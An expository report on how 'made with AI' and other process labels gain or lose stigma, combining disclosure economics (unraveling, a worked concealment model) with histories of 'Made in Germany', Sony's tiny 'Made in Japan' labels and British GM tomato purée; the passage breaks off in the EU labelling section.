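# How the Meaning of "Made with AI" Labels Changes, and When People Disclose AI Use Truthfully

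## What a label changes, and when telling the truth pays

An AI label is any statement by a maker, platform or third party that AI helped make something. Examples include the words "AI-generated" under a picture, a sentence in a research paper about the use of a chatbot, and a company's description of its product as "AI-powered". Sellers have long used similar labels for country of origin or farming method, and the same label can put buyers off and then attract them a few years later.

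Stigma is the loss in value when buyers or colleagues see the label on a thing that is otherwise the same. Prestige is the corresponding gain. Researchers measure the stigma of AI as a disclosure penalty, which is the drop in trust, price or rating when a maker discloses AI use and the work itself stays the same. A maker who expects stigma can label the work and accept the loss, stop using the process, or conceal it by staying silent or denying it. Where a label carries prestige, makers may overclaim, meaning they claim a process or origin they did not use, or used less than they state. Overclaiming about AI is called AI washing. Exposure happens when someone other than the maker discovers the concealed use or false claim.

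Some makers tell the truth even when it hurts them. Others weigh the consequences, which economists have studied since the 1970s, mostly in markets for food, insurance and used cars.

### Properties that buyers cannot check

Golan, Kuchler and Mitchell (2000), in *Economics of Food Labeling*, a report for the US Department of Agriculture, sort the properties of goods by when a buyer can judge them. The size, colour and price of a can of tuna are search attributes, because shoppers can see them before they buy. Taste is an experience attribute, because shoppers learn it by eating the tuna. Whether the crew caught the fish without harming dolphins is a credence attribute, because shoppers can never tell from the can or its contents. The term goes back to a 1973 paper by Michael Darby and Edi Karni. Adalja, Liaukonytė and colleagues (2021), in *Direct and Indirect Effects of Mandatory GMO Disclosure*,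 give organic status and genetically modified ingredients as examples of credence attributes.

AI use is usually a credence attribute too. A reader who finishes a short story can judge its quality, but the text doesn't show how it was drafted. Sometimes a careful buyer can find out from traces such as an odd hand in a picture or an invented reference in a paper.

Labels on credence attributes come in two forms. A presence label states that the maker used a process ("AI-generated", "contains GMO"), and an absence label states that the maker did not ("human-made", "non-GMO"). Different producers have a reason to pay for each, as the chapter on biotech food in the same USDA Economic Research Service report explains. The biotech company Calgene voluntarily labelled its Flav'r Sav'r tomato because the modification gave shoppers something they might want. Most modified crops of the time made farming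 cheaper but gave shoppers no noticeable benefit, so their producers had no incentive to label them. Producers who avoided the technology did have an incentive, but a credible label was expensive for them. They gave up the savings from the modified crop, had to keep their grain separate at each stage, and then had to convince buyers with laboratory tests or records that tracked the goods.

Who decides that a label appears and who checks it also matter. The maker chooses whether to use a voluntary label, while a law or a body with power over the maker requires a mandatory one. Either kind can also be certified, which means that an outside party checks the claim. All three practices are more than a century old. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), a review of the economic literature, traces voluntary disclosure in the United States to the Chicago Board of Trade's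 wheat grades of 1848. An electrical testing bureau founded by insurers in 1894 examined fittings for a fee, and federal mandates began with the Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906.

Golan and colleagues divide certification into four services: setting a standard, testing against it, certifying the result and punishing false claims. They add that a claim becomes more reliable as the penalty for fraud and the chance of being caught increase. But certifiers have their own interests. Dranove and Jin describe vehicle inspectors who can win business by passing cars that should fail a smog test, and sellers who shop around among certifiers until one gives them a good grade.

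### The unraveling argument

According to a well-known argument that economists call unraveling, none of this should matter much because people will disclose honestly without being forced to. Two 1981 papers set it out.

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, uses the example of boxes of apples. A buyer knows that a box holds between zero and 100 apples but cannot see inside. The seller knows the number. He may write any true statement on the box, including a vague one such as "at least six apples", or write nothing, but he may not lie. Anyone can count the apples afterwards at no cost.

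Suppose buyers assume a blank box holds the average number of apples and pay for 50. Every seller with more than 50 then does better to write the number down. The remaining blank boxes hold between zero and 50, about 25 on average, so buyers pay for 25, and every seller with more than 25 writes the number down too. The average among blank boxes falls to about 12, then six, then three, and so on until buyers assume a blank box is empty. The same reasoning applies to vague labels. If a box is labeled "at least six apples", buyers conclude that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written seven.

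Grossman's formal proof starts with two sellers who make the same statement about items of different quality. Buyers cannot tell the items apart, so they pay a price between what each would fetch if its quality were known. The seller of the better item would get more by stating its quality exactly, which he is always free to do. He therefore does so, and the two sellers cannot go on making the same statement.

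He was surprised by how few assumptions the argument needs. It holds even for a monopolist who will never see the buyer again. A law against lying is enough, and also requiring disclosure adds nothing.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches the same result with a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and earns more commission the more he sells. He can withhold any of the data but cannot misreport it. Milgrom considers only outcomes in which the buyer acts in his own interest after every possible report, which rules out a buyer who has resolved to ignore the salesman. In all of these outcomes, the salesman reveals everything relevant, and the buyer assumes that anything he withholds is unfavourable.

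In Grossman's market, the seller of an empty box stays silent, and buyers infer that it is empty because every other seller has disclosed what is in theirs. Where buyers dislike AI, a maker who used it is like the seller of the empty box, and a maker who did not is like the seller of a full one. The argument therefore gives a reason to expect non-users to label their work, provided they can prove their claim, but no reason to expect users to label theirs.

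### Where the argument stops working

Dranove and Jin list eight conditions for unraveling. Quality must vary along a single scale, and buyers must pay more for any improvement. Sellers must know their own quality, disclosure must be free, and competing sellers must not react strategically to one another. Buyers must be alike, know the range of quality on offer, and draw the right conclusion when a seller discloses nothing. Several of these conditions don't hold for most labels about how something was made.

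The most obvious difficulty is proof. Milgrom points out that his buyer must be able to verify a statement like "I have reported everything I know", which he calls an extreme form of the assumption. A buyer looking at an unlabelled illustration does not know whether there is anything to report. The buyer can also infer much less from silence in a weaker version of Milgrom's model, where he can take in only a few of many pieces of information. The salesman reports his few best facts, and the buyer assumes only that the rest are no better than the least favourable one reported. Packages and web pages are crowded, so a missing line about AI may be only mildly bad news.

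Grossman argues that sellers who cannot prove their quality directly can offer a warranty. A car seller cannot easily demonstrate that a car is well built, but he can promise to pay if it breaks down, and only the seller of a good car can afford that promise. This works only if some event after the sale, such as a breakdown, happens more often with the bad product. If a machine-drafted story reads exactly like a human one, there is no such event, and the closest equivalent is someone discovering that a machine drafted it.

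Buyers may also fail to notice silence. Dranove and Jin report that restaurants usually did not show their hygiene results until a regulation forced them to, and diners went on eating there. In a laboratory game in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), one player held private information and chose whether to pass it on to another, who then had to act. Players passed on favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence, at least until they got repeated feedback. The players who withheld information expected this, and their expectations were accurate on average. The game is stronger evidence against unraveling than the restaurant case, because nothing else could explain the silence in the laboratory.

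Field evidence is harder to interpret. Golan and colleagues cite a study by Eliza Mojduszka and Julie Caswell of American groceries in 1992 and 1993, before nutrition labels became compulsory. Nearly all cereals, yogurts, salted snacks and margarine spreads carried a voluntary label, whatever their nutritional quality. Golan and colleagues treat this as evidence against Grossman's argument, because they expected only the better products to carry labels. But it could equally support his argument, since complete unraveling would also leave nearly all products labelled.

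Disclosure can also fail when buyers dislike a property for reasons unrelated to quality, or when only some of them dislike it, because buyers then don't agree on how to rank the products. One buyer avoids AI pictures out of concern for illustrators, another does not care, and a third is looking for them. *Strategic Information Disclosure* (Hotz and Xiao, 2006) shows that when products differ in several ways and buyers' tastes differ too, both good and bad producers may withhold information about quality even though disclosure is free. As Dranove and Jin summarise the reason, better-informed buyers can become more sensitive to price, and the firms end up in a price war.

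Silence in such a market is a poor guide to quality, and a label can be too. *Labeling Food Processes* (Messer, Costanigro and Kaiser, 2017) reviews research on labels that describe how food is produced. According to a University of Delaware summary, it covers more than 90 studies and concludes that these labels can satisfy a real demand but can also stigmatise conventional food when there is no scientific evidence that it does harm. A maker who believes that buyers will misread a label has an honest reason to stay silent. For food, the Council for Agricultural Science and Technology (CAST) recommends that any package with a "contains" or "free of" claim about a process also carry a statement of the current scientific consensus on whether the process matters.

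When voluntary disclosure fails, the usual response is to make it mandatory. Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research*, argue for this in science because the researcher who discloses AI use bears the burden while the research system as a whole benefits. But Kuchler, Greene and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond Nutrition and Organic Labels*, note that a mandate may add nothing where buyers can already work out what they want to know without a label. Golan and colleagues expect a mandatory label to cause confusion unless somebody also supplies standards, tests and enforcement, and for AI use the tests are the difficult part.

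### Stigma that shows and stigma that can stay hidden

The sociologist Erving Goffman drew a distinction in *Stigma* (1963) that fits the problem. He called people discredited if others already know about their stigma or can see it at once, as with a facial disfigurement, and discreditable if others do not know, as with a former psychiatric patient whose past does not show. Discredited people have to manage awkward encounters. Discreditable people have to manage information by deciding whether to tell, whom to tell and when, with the risk that somebody else will tell first.

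Goffman wrote about people meeting face to face, and his ideas apply imperfectly to goods, since an illustrator can stop using AI software tomorrow but a former patient cannot undo the past. His distinction between the discredited and the discreditable still separates two situations that look alike in a survey of attitudes. Work with visible traces of AI is discredited with or without a label, so its maker loses little by adding one. Work without traces is discreditable, and its maker must decide whether to disclose. As tools improve and the traces disappear, makers move from the first situation to the second without any change in attitudes to AI.

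### When concealment pays

How much a maker in the discreditable position gains by staying silent depends on what buyers already suspect. The small model below is this report's own illustration, and its numbers are invented.

Some makers use a process that buyers dislike. Buyers pay s less for an item they know was made with the process than for one they know was not, so a presence label costs its maker s. When an item has no label, buyers think there is a probability q that its maker used the process, so they take qs off the price. A maker who used the process without disclosing it has a probability d of being exposed after the sale. Exposure costs that maker L, which covers refunds, lost customers and damage to reputation.

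A user who discloses loses s. One who conceals loses qs straight away and, on average, another dL through exposure. Concealment is the cheaper course when qs + dL is less than s, which can be rearranged as

s(1 − q) > dL.

The left side is what a person saves by not disclosing AI use, and the right side is their expected loss from staying silent. If s = 20, d = 0.3 and L = 40, the expected loss is 0.3 × 40 = 12.

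Suppose 20 makers in 100 use the process. If they all stay silent, no item has a label and q is 0.2. Silence saves 20 × 0.8 = 16, which is more than 12, so every user conceals their use of the process.

Now suppose 60 in 100 use AI. If they all stayed silent, q would be 0.6 and silence would save only 8, so some of them do better to disclose. Each disclosure lowers q, the share of users in the unlabelled group, so silence saves more for those who remain. Users stop switching to disclosure when q reaches 0.4, where silence saves exactly 12. The 40 non-users then make up 60% of the unlabelled group, so the group has about 67 members, 27 of them silent users. The other 33 users, about 56% of all users, have disclosed.

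With 90 users in 100, q settles at 0.4 again. The ten non-users now make up 60% of an unlabelled group of about 17, so only about seven users stay silent and about 93% of users disclose.

| Makers who use the process | q for unlabelled items | Users who disclose | Loss to each honest non-user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.2 | none | 4 |
| 60% | 0.4 | about 56% | 8 |
| 90% | 0.4 | about 93% | 8 |

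Stigma is 20 in every row. Disclosure rises from zero to nearly universal because AI use has spread, and staying silent protects users less when buyers suspect everyone. Lower stigma could also raise disclosure. If s fell to 12 or below, every user would disclose, however rare AI use was. A rise in disclosure is therefore weak evidence that people have stopped minding, because either change could cause it.

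The price gap between labelled and unlabelled goods understates the stigma when buyers suspect that some unlabelled goods were made with AI. With q at 0.4, unlabelled items already sell for 8 less than they would if buyers were sure no AI was used, so a labelled item sells for only 12 less than an unlabelled one, although the stigma is 20. Similarly, researchers testing the disclosure penalty will find a penalty smaller than the underlying dislike if the people who see no label suspect AI anyway.

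Stronger enforcement works by raising the product of d and L. If the chance of exposure rises from 0.3 to 0.5, the risk rises to 20, which equals the whole stigma, so silence is no better than disclosure at any level of use.

The last column of the table shows that honest non-users lose money too. At 60% use, they receive 8 less per item because buyers cannot distinguish them from silent users, so a believable absence label could be worth at most 8 to them. At 20% use the figure is 4, so there is less reason to pay for certification while a process is still rare. If certification costs less than 8 and all the non-users at 60% buy it, only silent users remain without a label. Buyers can then infer that any maker without a label used the process, and the market unravels after all.

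The model rests on several assumptions, and relaxing them changes the picture.

The model assumes that users are identical, but in reality they differ in how much they would lose if exposed. A newspaper with a reputation to protect might face L = 80, which makes the risk 24, so it discloses regardless of what buyers suspect. For an anonymous seller with L = 5, the risk is 1.5, and staying silent is better until q passes 0.92. The first labels would therefore probably come from makers with reputations to protect. Wu, Zhang and Mehra model the disclosure problem for a platform, and Fourie models it for the co-authors of a research paper.

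This assumes that buyers know how common AI use is. If 60% of makers use AI but buyers still believe that 20% do, silence saves a maker 16 and every maker who uses AI conceals it. If buyers knew the true share, 56% of those makers would disclose. Jin and colleagues found a similar effect in the laboratory, where people gained by withholding information because others were not suspicious enough of their silence.

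Nobody makes a false denial in this example, but suppose buyers believed any maker who wrote "human-made". At 60% use, a user who stays silent loses 20 on average, 8 from suspicion and 12 from exposure. A false denial removes the 8, so it is the better choice unless being exposed as a liar costs more than about 67, compared with 40 for being exposed after staying silent. At 20% use, the threshold is about 53. The temptation to lie therefore grows as the process spreads and silence loses its value.

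The same arithmetic applies to a process that buyers prize. Let a presence label add a premium m to the price. A maker who did not use the process and says nothing receives qm, the part of the premium that buyers allow for on unlabelled goods. A false label brings in the whole of m, less the expected cost of exposure. Overclaiming therefore pays when

m(1 − q) > dL,

as long as buyers still believe the label. Here honest labelling adds to the temptation. Genuine users have every reason to label their goods, so the unlabelled goods come almost entirely from non-users, q is close to zero, and the condition comes down to m > dL. With a premium of 20 and a risk of 12, overclaiming pays.

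Overclaiming pays until buyers discount the label enough. Suppose 20 of 100 makers use the prized process and truthfully say so, and the label is worth 20 to each of them. False claims spread until about 13 of the 80 non-users are overclaiming. Only 60% of labels are then true, and the label's value to each honest user has fallen to 12.

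## "Made in Germany" and "Made in Japan"

In the 1880s, German knives arrived in British shops marked "Sheffield" because buyers paid more for Sheffield steel. Parliament passed a law against this overclaiming in 1887, and the phrase "Made in Germany" spread as a side effect.

### The law of 1887

British manufacturers had complained about false marks since the 1850s. By 1886 export growth had been weak for about ten years, and a Royal Commission on trade listed German goods passed off as British among the lesser causes of the depression. It was the only cause for which the commissioners recommended legislation, according to *'Hidden' British Protectionism* (Harvey, 2021), a master's dissertation at the London School of Economics and the first detailed study of the law since 1933. The Cutlers' Company, which represented the Sheffield steel and cutlery trade, then advised the government on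 the draft law.

Accounts differ on who applied the false marks. In 1859 the academic Leone Levi blamed German firms. In 1886 a Sheffield newspaper blamed merchants who passed off German cutlery as local. The conservative Prussian newspaper *Kreuzzeitung* blamed English middlemen, who it claimed had brought in large quantities of German goods under an English stamp. Its article appears in German History Intersections' *Article from the Austrian Patent Office Journal* (1902). A German newspaper had an obvious reason to blame the English, but evidence from Britain partly supports its claim. Several manufacturers told a parliamentary committee in 1890 that merchants imported unmarked foreign goods and added misleading marks once the goods had cleared customs. A merchant who did this bought at the German price and sold at the English one. Buyers could rarely tell the difference, and one watchmaker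 pointed out that committee members had bought German watches sold as English.

Under the *Merchandise Marks Act 1887*, as published in the Irish Statute Book, anyone who applied a false description to goods, or sold goods that carried one, risked up to two years in prison, with or without hard labour, and the loss of the goods. The accused had to prove their innocence, for example by showing that they had no intent to defraud. Sellers of marked goods also guaranteed to the buyer that the mark was true, unless both sides agreed otherwise in writing.

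The Act required a mark of origin only on imports that carried something suggesting they were British. A foreign product with the name or trade mark of a British manufacturer or dealer, for instance, could enter only if the country of origin stood beside that name. Goods with no writing on them needed no mark. People often wrongly describe the Act as requiring a mark on every import, as Ulrich (2012) does in *'Made in Germany'*, an article for the broadcaster Deutsche Welle.

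Customs officers interpreted "suggested" broadly. The barrister Howard Payn explained the rules to traders in an 1888 guide, which German History Intersections' *"Made in Germany" was Made in Britain* reprints in part. The words "superfine make" on a label from a non-English-speaking country counted as a false claim of British manufacture. Single words such as "patent" or "warranted", measurements in yards or feet, and "& Co." after a firm's name possibly did too. Traders could fix the problem by adding a statement such as "manufactured in Germany". American goods could carry English descriptions freely, since English was the language of their country of origin.

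As a result, most of the items that customs detained in 1888 and 1889 bore no fraudulent mark and simply had descriptions in English, according to what the deputy chairman of the Board of Customs told the 1890 committee. Germany supplied less than a tenth of British imports but nearly half of the goods that customs stopped in the first year. A German firm that wanted to label its products in English for English shoppers had to state where the products came from.

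The lawmakers' motives were mixed. Courtney Boyle, the civil servant who did most to design the Act, said it was meant to stop sellers from deceiving buyers and from trading on others' good names. Some manufacturers wanted more. The chairman of a hemp spinners' association favoured marks on all foreign goods because his members paid heavy tariffs abroad, and the MP Howard Vincent proposed stamping every import "made abroad". The committee rejected his amendment. The Act had passed easily in 1887, with the support of free traders, because it was aimed at fraud. Harvey concludes that it was at least partly protectionist, which seems fair, but the Act let unmarked German goods through, which Parliament would have had no reason to allow if it had simply wanted to shame them.

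### How sellers avoided the mark

While German origin put buyers off, sellers looked for legal ways to hide it. The journalist Ernest Edwin Williams described several in *Made in Germany*, his best-selling 1896 attack on British complacency. Importers stamped the box but not the goods inside, and shops then sold German files as English. Others shipped pianos and bicycles in pieces and assembled them in England. One German firm sold sewing machines with "Singers" or "North-British Sewing Machines" in large letters and "Made in Germany" in small letters underneath the treadle.

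These methods kept the price advantage of an English-looking article and reduced the chance of punishment, so concealment was still profitable. The simplest method was to import unmarked goods. Harvey makes this point when discussing the number of goods customs detained, which fell from 5,677 in the year to March 1889 to 3,403 two years later. A government committee took such figures as a sign that fraud had declined, but they would also have fallen if exporters had started sending unmarked goods.

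Merchants had a reason to dislike origin marks even where nobody minded German goods. A merchant who had spent money finding a good supplier did not want customers to learn the supplier's address. Kenric Murray, who spoke for the London Chamber of Commerce in 1890, argued that merchants were entitled to some secrecy about their suppliers. He also thought buyers cared only about price and quality, not nationality. If so, the stigma was already weak, and the merchants were mainly protecting their commissions.

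By 1890, three years after the Act, German makers had begun to want the mark, but middlemen were trying to conceal where the goods came from. John Kay, who represented a large textile importer in Glasgow, told the committee that the German manufacturer liked the Act and put his own name on the goods whenever he could. The manufacturer would have added his town too, but Kay's side restrained him "as much as possible".

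### From warning to recommendation

Other evidence from the same year is consistent with Kay's account. The British consul general in Berlin, who had no stake in German sales, reported that foreign buyers were frequently asking for goods described as "made in Germany" and were dealing directly with German merchants more often. Harvey takes the report from *The Economist* of August 1890.

Williams made the idea famous when he called the Act a free advertisement for German manufactures. In his account, the label told buyers where goods came from and they judged the quality for themselves, so prestige had little to do with it. A colonial shopkeeper orders goods from London, finds "Made in Germany" on them, and realises that the London merchant has taken a commission. On his next trip to Europe, he visits Germany to buy from the factory. While there, he also orders other German goods, including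 things he would previously have bought from English makers.

Williams himself thought that the Act mattered little either way, since it applied to only part of Britain's imports. His list of the real causes of German success included technical education, tariffs that protected the home market, cheap rail freight, helpful consuls and a willingness to adapt to what customers wanted. He was writing to alarm his readers, and not everybody was convinced. Harold Cox answered him in a series of newspaper articles that the free-trade Cobden Club republished as *Are We Ruined by the Germans?*

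His book still provides some evidence, because it notes that many foreign products, such as matches, carried an origin stamp that the law did not require. Some exporters may have added it only as a precaution, since a needless stamp cost less than a delay at the port. But few would have added one if they thought it would lose them many sales. The sewing machine firm was hiding its stamp in the same period, so the meaning of the mark evidently varied from one product to another.

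The clearest evidence that the label's meaning had reversed comes from 1902, when a trade body, the Bacon Curers' Association, took several English merchants to court for selling English goods as "Made in Germany". The Austrian patent journal reported the case and quoted a broader claim from the newspaper *Kreuzzeitung* that English manufacturers were using the label without permission as an advertisement. According to the newspaper, the label had changed from a deterrent into "a recommendation". It added that importers had for some years been free to write just "foreign made", but that German suppliers had kept using "Made in Germany".

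The newspaper was flattering its readers, and it reported only the start of legal proceedings, not a verdict. We also can't tell from one lawsuit how common the practice was. Still, merchants risk prosecution for a false label only if they expect it to sell more goods. Fifteen years earlier, British sellers had been putting English marks on German products, and now some of them were apparently putting German marks on English ones.

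### What the trade figures show

Harvey tested whether the Act kept foreign goods out of Britain. He first took monthly import figures from *The Economist* for December 1885 to December 1889 and looked for a change from January 1888, when customs began to enforce the Act. Imports of manufactured goods dipped below their trend in 1888, but he found no significant change over 1888 and 1889 together. This pattern would fit a short disruption while exporters got used to the rules.

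Total imports could hide a fall in German goods, so he also compared countries. He collected annual British imports for 1875 to 1900 from 11 countries that together supplied about three-quarters of the total, and estimated this equation:

log(imports) = b₀ + b₁ × export prices + b₂ × openness + b₃ × D + country effect + year effect + error

Openness is the exporting country's exports as a share of its national income. D equals one for Germany and Belgium from 1888 to 1893 and zero otherwise. Harvey chose these two countries because customs stopped their goods more often than their share of trade would suggest. The country effect removes lasting differences between countries, such as distance, and the year effect removes events that affected every country at once, such as a slump. b₃ then measures how much German and Belgian sales to Britain rose or fell after the Act compared with other countries'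 sales.

If the Act had worked as a barrier, b₃ would be negative. Harvey found that it was positive for total imports. Among six types of goods that customs often stopped, it was positive for china, books, wine, toys and woollens and negative only for glass. Only the wine result was statistically significant. Harvey sees some support for the idea of free advertising, but one significant result in seven could easily be luck. The figures are better evidence against the claim that the Act protected British industry. That evidence is incomplete, though, because the trade returns did not list German cutlery separately, and the cutlers had campaigned hardest for the law.

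Harvey found an effect in the shipping trade. Much of Germany's trade with distant markets changed ships at British ports, where customs inspected the goods as if they were going to British shops. A Liverpool shipowners' representative described how officers at Folkestone had stopped Belgian gloves labelled "Neptune". The gloves missed a sailing on 29 August and left on 19 September, and the shipping line lost all of that customer's business. Foreign exporters could avoid such delays by shipping directly.

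Harvey tested this in India, Britain's largest export market. German sales there rose from 1.9 million rupees in 1887 to 16.9 million in 1890, and Germany's share of Indian imports rose from about 0.3% in 1888 to 2.5% in 1890. Using the same kind of equation for Indian imports, Harvey estimates that the Act increased imports from Germany and Belgium by about 500%, making them six times as large. The 95% confidence interval for the increase is wide, from 68% to 2,045%. The share of German exports that went through British ports fell from 16% in 1887 to 6% in 1895.

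The Indian estimate is hard to believe, and Harvey explains why it is probably too high. German exports to Asia were already growing, and Parliament passed the Act partly because of that growth. In 1890 Germany also began to subsidise a shipping line that called at Bombay, but allowing for this lowers his estimate only to 429%. Some of the jump may also come from how trade was recorded. If Indian officials recorded goods under the country that shipped them, German products that came through London would have counted as British, and a switch to shipping them directly would have looked like a surge in German sales.

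Britain's share of Indian imports fell from 79% in 1887 to 70% in 1892. Germany had gained much less than that by 1890, so other countries probably took most of what Britain lost. The Act probably damaged Britain's re-export trade, but it is unclear by how much.

### Why the meaning changed

According to the popular story, Britain introduced the "Made in Germany" label to stigmatize German goods, and the label ended up making Germany's reputation. This story combines three separate explanations.

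One explanation is that the goods got better. A German had described some of the country's exports as *"billig und schnell"*, roughly "cheap and quick". Williams wrote that by 1896 the insult "cheap and nasty" applied only to a shrinking part of them. German firms had hired Englishmen to teach them, sent their own people to learn English methods, and bought the latest machines. *Made in Germany*, on the German government's information site deutschland.de, also attributes the label's reputation to product quality. The economic historian Werner Abelshauser, whom Ulrich interviewed, argues that German engineering was already ahead of British in 1887. He dates the label's real triumph to the years after the Second World War, when German industry specialised in customised work.

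Another explanation is that the mark was free advertising. It certainly helped buyers find German suppliers, as Williams and the consul both described. But it publicized every product that carried it equally, and if most had been poor, buyers would have learned to avoid German goods faster.

The third explanation depends on the mark being compulsory for many goods. Origin is a credence attribute, so while merchants sold German knives as Sheffield ones, satisfied customers credited Sheffield. Once the blades had to carry "Made in Germany", customers credited Germany, and no German firm had to be the first to admit an unpopular origin. A voluntary mark might have taken much longer to appear, because every firm would have had a reason to wait for others to improve the mark's reputation.

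But compulsory marking alone can't have created the reputation. Belgian exporters were under the same rules, and customs stopped their goods nearly twice as often as Belgium's share of British imports would suggest, yet "Made in Belgium" never became a comparable recommendation. Most plausibly, better goods earned the reputation and the compulsory mark tied it to Germany. Trade figures can't test this directly, because nobody can observe how German firms would have done without the mark.

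### "Made in Japan" and the smallest permitted label

After the Second World War, Japanese exporters had the same problem in the United States, where the law also required a mark of origin. Americans knew Japan for toys, textiles and matches, and according to *The New 'Made in Japan'*, a business history paper, they often joked that its goods were poor imitations. Akio Morita, a co-founder of the company that became Sony, first travelled abroad in 1953 to look for export markets. Time magazine later described his dismay that "made in Japan" was a mocking phrase for bad workmanship.

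Sony had to put "Made in Japan" on its exports, and the encyclopedia entry *Morita, Akio* quotes Morita as saying "we were ashamed so we made the label as small as possible". The fact-checking site Snopes dates the practice to as late as 1969 and quotes an account of how Sony placed the label where few people would notice it. More than once the company made it smaller than the legal minimum, and US customs inspectors turned the shipments back. Most American customers did not know that Sony was Japanese, and Morita did what he could to keep it that way. Snopes rejects the legend that Japan renamed a town "Usa" so that exporters could write "Made in USA", because the town had its name long before the war and inspectors this strict would not have accepted the mark.

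The company's name also helped hide its origin. In a passage reprinted by UEFAP, a website for students of academic English, Morita explained that "Sony" had no other meaning in any language. Because the company wrote it in roman letters, people in many countries could take it for a word in their own language.

Yet Morita would not also hide Sony's name. An American company offered him a large order for radios on condition that it could sell them under its own brand. His colleagues in Tokyo wanted to accept. The Business Standard's *The day Sony's founder refused to become a supplier* (2021) reports that he declined and promised to make Sony's name as famous as the buyer's within fifty years. The website The Fab, which draws on his autobiography, identifies the buyer as the watch company Bulova and the order as 100,000 radios. Morita hid where the radios were made, but he wanted Sony to get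 the credit if they were good.

Shrinking the origin label made sense for Sony but did little for other Japanese exporters. When the best makers hide their origin, buyers judge the country by everyone else's products. The compulsory label limited this harm because a curious customer could still find it. Press coverage also helped. *Time*'s *Japan Small Wonder*, from about 1963, reported that Sony had done as much as any company to destroy the image of Japanese goods as cheap and imitative. By then an Italian manufacturer had been selling a lookalike radio called "Somy", so Sony's name was worth copying several years before the company stopped shrinking its origin label.

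### How Japanese firms came to use their origin

Carmakers presented themselves as Japanese earlier and more openly. In the 1960s and 1970s, Toyota dealers offered customers who took a test drive a chance to win a portable Sony television, and other advertisements promoted cars with special compartments for cameras. Americans already respected Japanese electronics and cameras, and the carmakers hoped this respect would extend to their cars, which Americans trusted less. They also had to persuade drivers that the cars could handle North American weather and roads. Subaru instead used the slogan "Subaru is not a Japanese Beetle", which mentioned the company's nationality while setting it apart from other imports.

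Suzuki (1980), in *The Changing Patterns of Advertising Strategy by Japanese Business Firms*, studied how such advertising changed. He analysed advertisements from four major Japanese industries in *Business Week* and *Newsweek* between 1965 and 1977 and found four stages, one after the other:

1. Nationality-supportive advertising, which, as the name suggests, presented the firms as Japanese.
2. Advertising about the attributes of the product.
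3. "Challenge and responses".
4. Advertising aimed at the world market.

It is surprising that nationality came first, since Sony was still hiding its own in the same years. This may be partly because the audiences differed. *Business Week* reached managers, who might want to know a potential supplier's country, while Sony was worried about shoppers handling a radio. Suzuki's sequence also suggests that Japanese firms mentioned their origin before it became an asset. They then moved on to the products themselves. His evidence covers what firms chose to advertise, not whether readers believed them.

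Papadopoulos, Heslop and colleagues (1987), in *Does Country-of-Origin Matter?*, asked consumers in several countries about foreign goods and found that Japanese products were rated favourably in every country surveyed. They concluded that over about 20 years Japanese marketers had replaced the "cheap" image of the 1950s and 1960s with one of high quality. British goods did badly on reliability, workmanship and overall quality, although a century earlier the witnesses for the Merchandise Marks Act had taken the superiority of British workmanship almost for granted.

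Their survey measured attitudes at one time, so their account of the 20-year change rests partly on their reading of older research. Repeated surveys of executives give firmer evidence. Researchers surveyed American executives by post about Japanese and American products in 1977, 1991 and 1992, and compared Japanese executives' answers from 1977 and 1992. Over those 15 years, the image of Japanese goods improved and that of American goods declined among executives in both countries. A preference for home products might explain the change among Japanese executives, but not among the Americans.

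Between 1991 and 1992 the image of Japanese goods in the United States worsened again. Products rarely deteriorate that much within a year. Trade with Japan was a bitter political subject at the time, and American advertisers were running patriotic campaigns against Japanese competitors, so the decline more likely came from changed feelings about the country than from changes in the goods. Papadopoulos and colleagues had also noticed that consumers may rate foreign products by their opinion of the country rather than of the products. A political quarrel can therefore cost exporters, within a year, some of the reputation their country's label gained through 20 years of better quality.

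## Genetically modified food

In 1996, two British supermarket chains labelled a product as genetically modified to help sell it. By 1999, the large chains were promising customers that their own-brand food contained no genetically modified ingredients. The label's reputation had changed in the opposite direction from that of "Made in Germany", which sellers first tried to hide and later copied.

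Genetic modification (GM) means changing the genes of a plant or animal in a laboratory. Food from GM crops usually looks and tastes like any other, so shoppers need a label to recognise it. No substantiated evidence shows that GM food is less healthy than other food, but Adalja and colleagues cite a 2018 survey in which 49% of American adults believed it was.

### The tomato purée

In February 1996 Sainsbury's began selling tins of purée made from GM tomatoes in 100 of its supermarkets, according to the Sainsbury Archive's *Genetically Modified Tomato Puree* (1996). Safeway sold it too. The biotech company Zeneca had slowed the enzyme that makes tomatoes rot, so the fruit kept more of its natural thickener, less went to waste and the crop yielded more paste.

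No law required a label, but the chains labeled the purée anyway. Chemistry in Britain (1996) reported that the tins carried a statement that the product was genetically modified and that the modification reduced waste and saved energy. The GM purée stood beside the ordinary version, with leaflets nearby. A writer for The Conversation recalled some twenty years later that the GM version was about 18% cheaper by weight.

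The economists Colin Carter and Guillaume Gruère wrote in the magazine Choices (2003) that the purée was a big hit in Britain because it cost less. They gave no sales figures, but an editor's note in Chemistry in Britain also recalls its early popularity. The label probably helped by giving shoppers a harmless reason for the low price, which they might otherwise have taken as a sign of poor quality.

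Later in 1996, American GM soybeans arrived in Europe, and Greenpeace and other environmental groups campaigned against them. Carter and Gruère add that many Europeans no longer trusted scientists on food, because in the mid-1990s they had been wrongly told that people could not catch mad cow disease. By early 1999 the argument over GM food had intensified. Marks & Spencer said it would remove all GM food from its shelves, Sainsbury's promised weeks later that its own-brand products would be GM-free, and the other chains followed. Sainsbury's also said it would stop selling the purée, and the last tins were gone by July 1999.

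The purée had not changed, and the campaign had started over a different crop. Nor is it clear that most customers had turned against the purée. Marks & Spencer told a House of Lords inquiry that its customers had demanded that it drop GM food, but when the Lords asked how many, it said a rather small percentage. Even fewer had asked for GM food. The writer who reports this exchange in The Conversation openly supports the technology, but the account makes commercial sense. A chain that dropped GM food pleased the few customers who objected and lost almost nobody, because hardly anyone came for GM purée. Once one chain had promised to be GM-free, the others risked looking careless if they did not follow. A fairly small amount of stigma was therefore enough to remove the product for everybody, including shoppers who were happy to save 18%.

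### How European makers avoided the label

The European Union began to require GM labels in 1997. It then tightened the rules in stages, according to the Cato Institute's *Another Look at Biotech Regulation*. From 1999 a food needed a label if modified DNA or protein made up more than 1% of an ingredient. The EU extended the requirement to additives and flavourings in 2000. In 2003 it adopted rules that also covered animal feed and highly refined oils, sugars and starches, and lowered the threshold to 0.9%.

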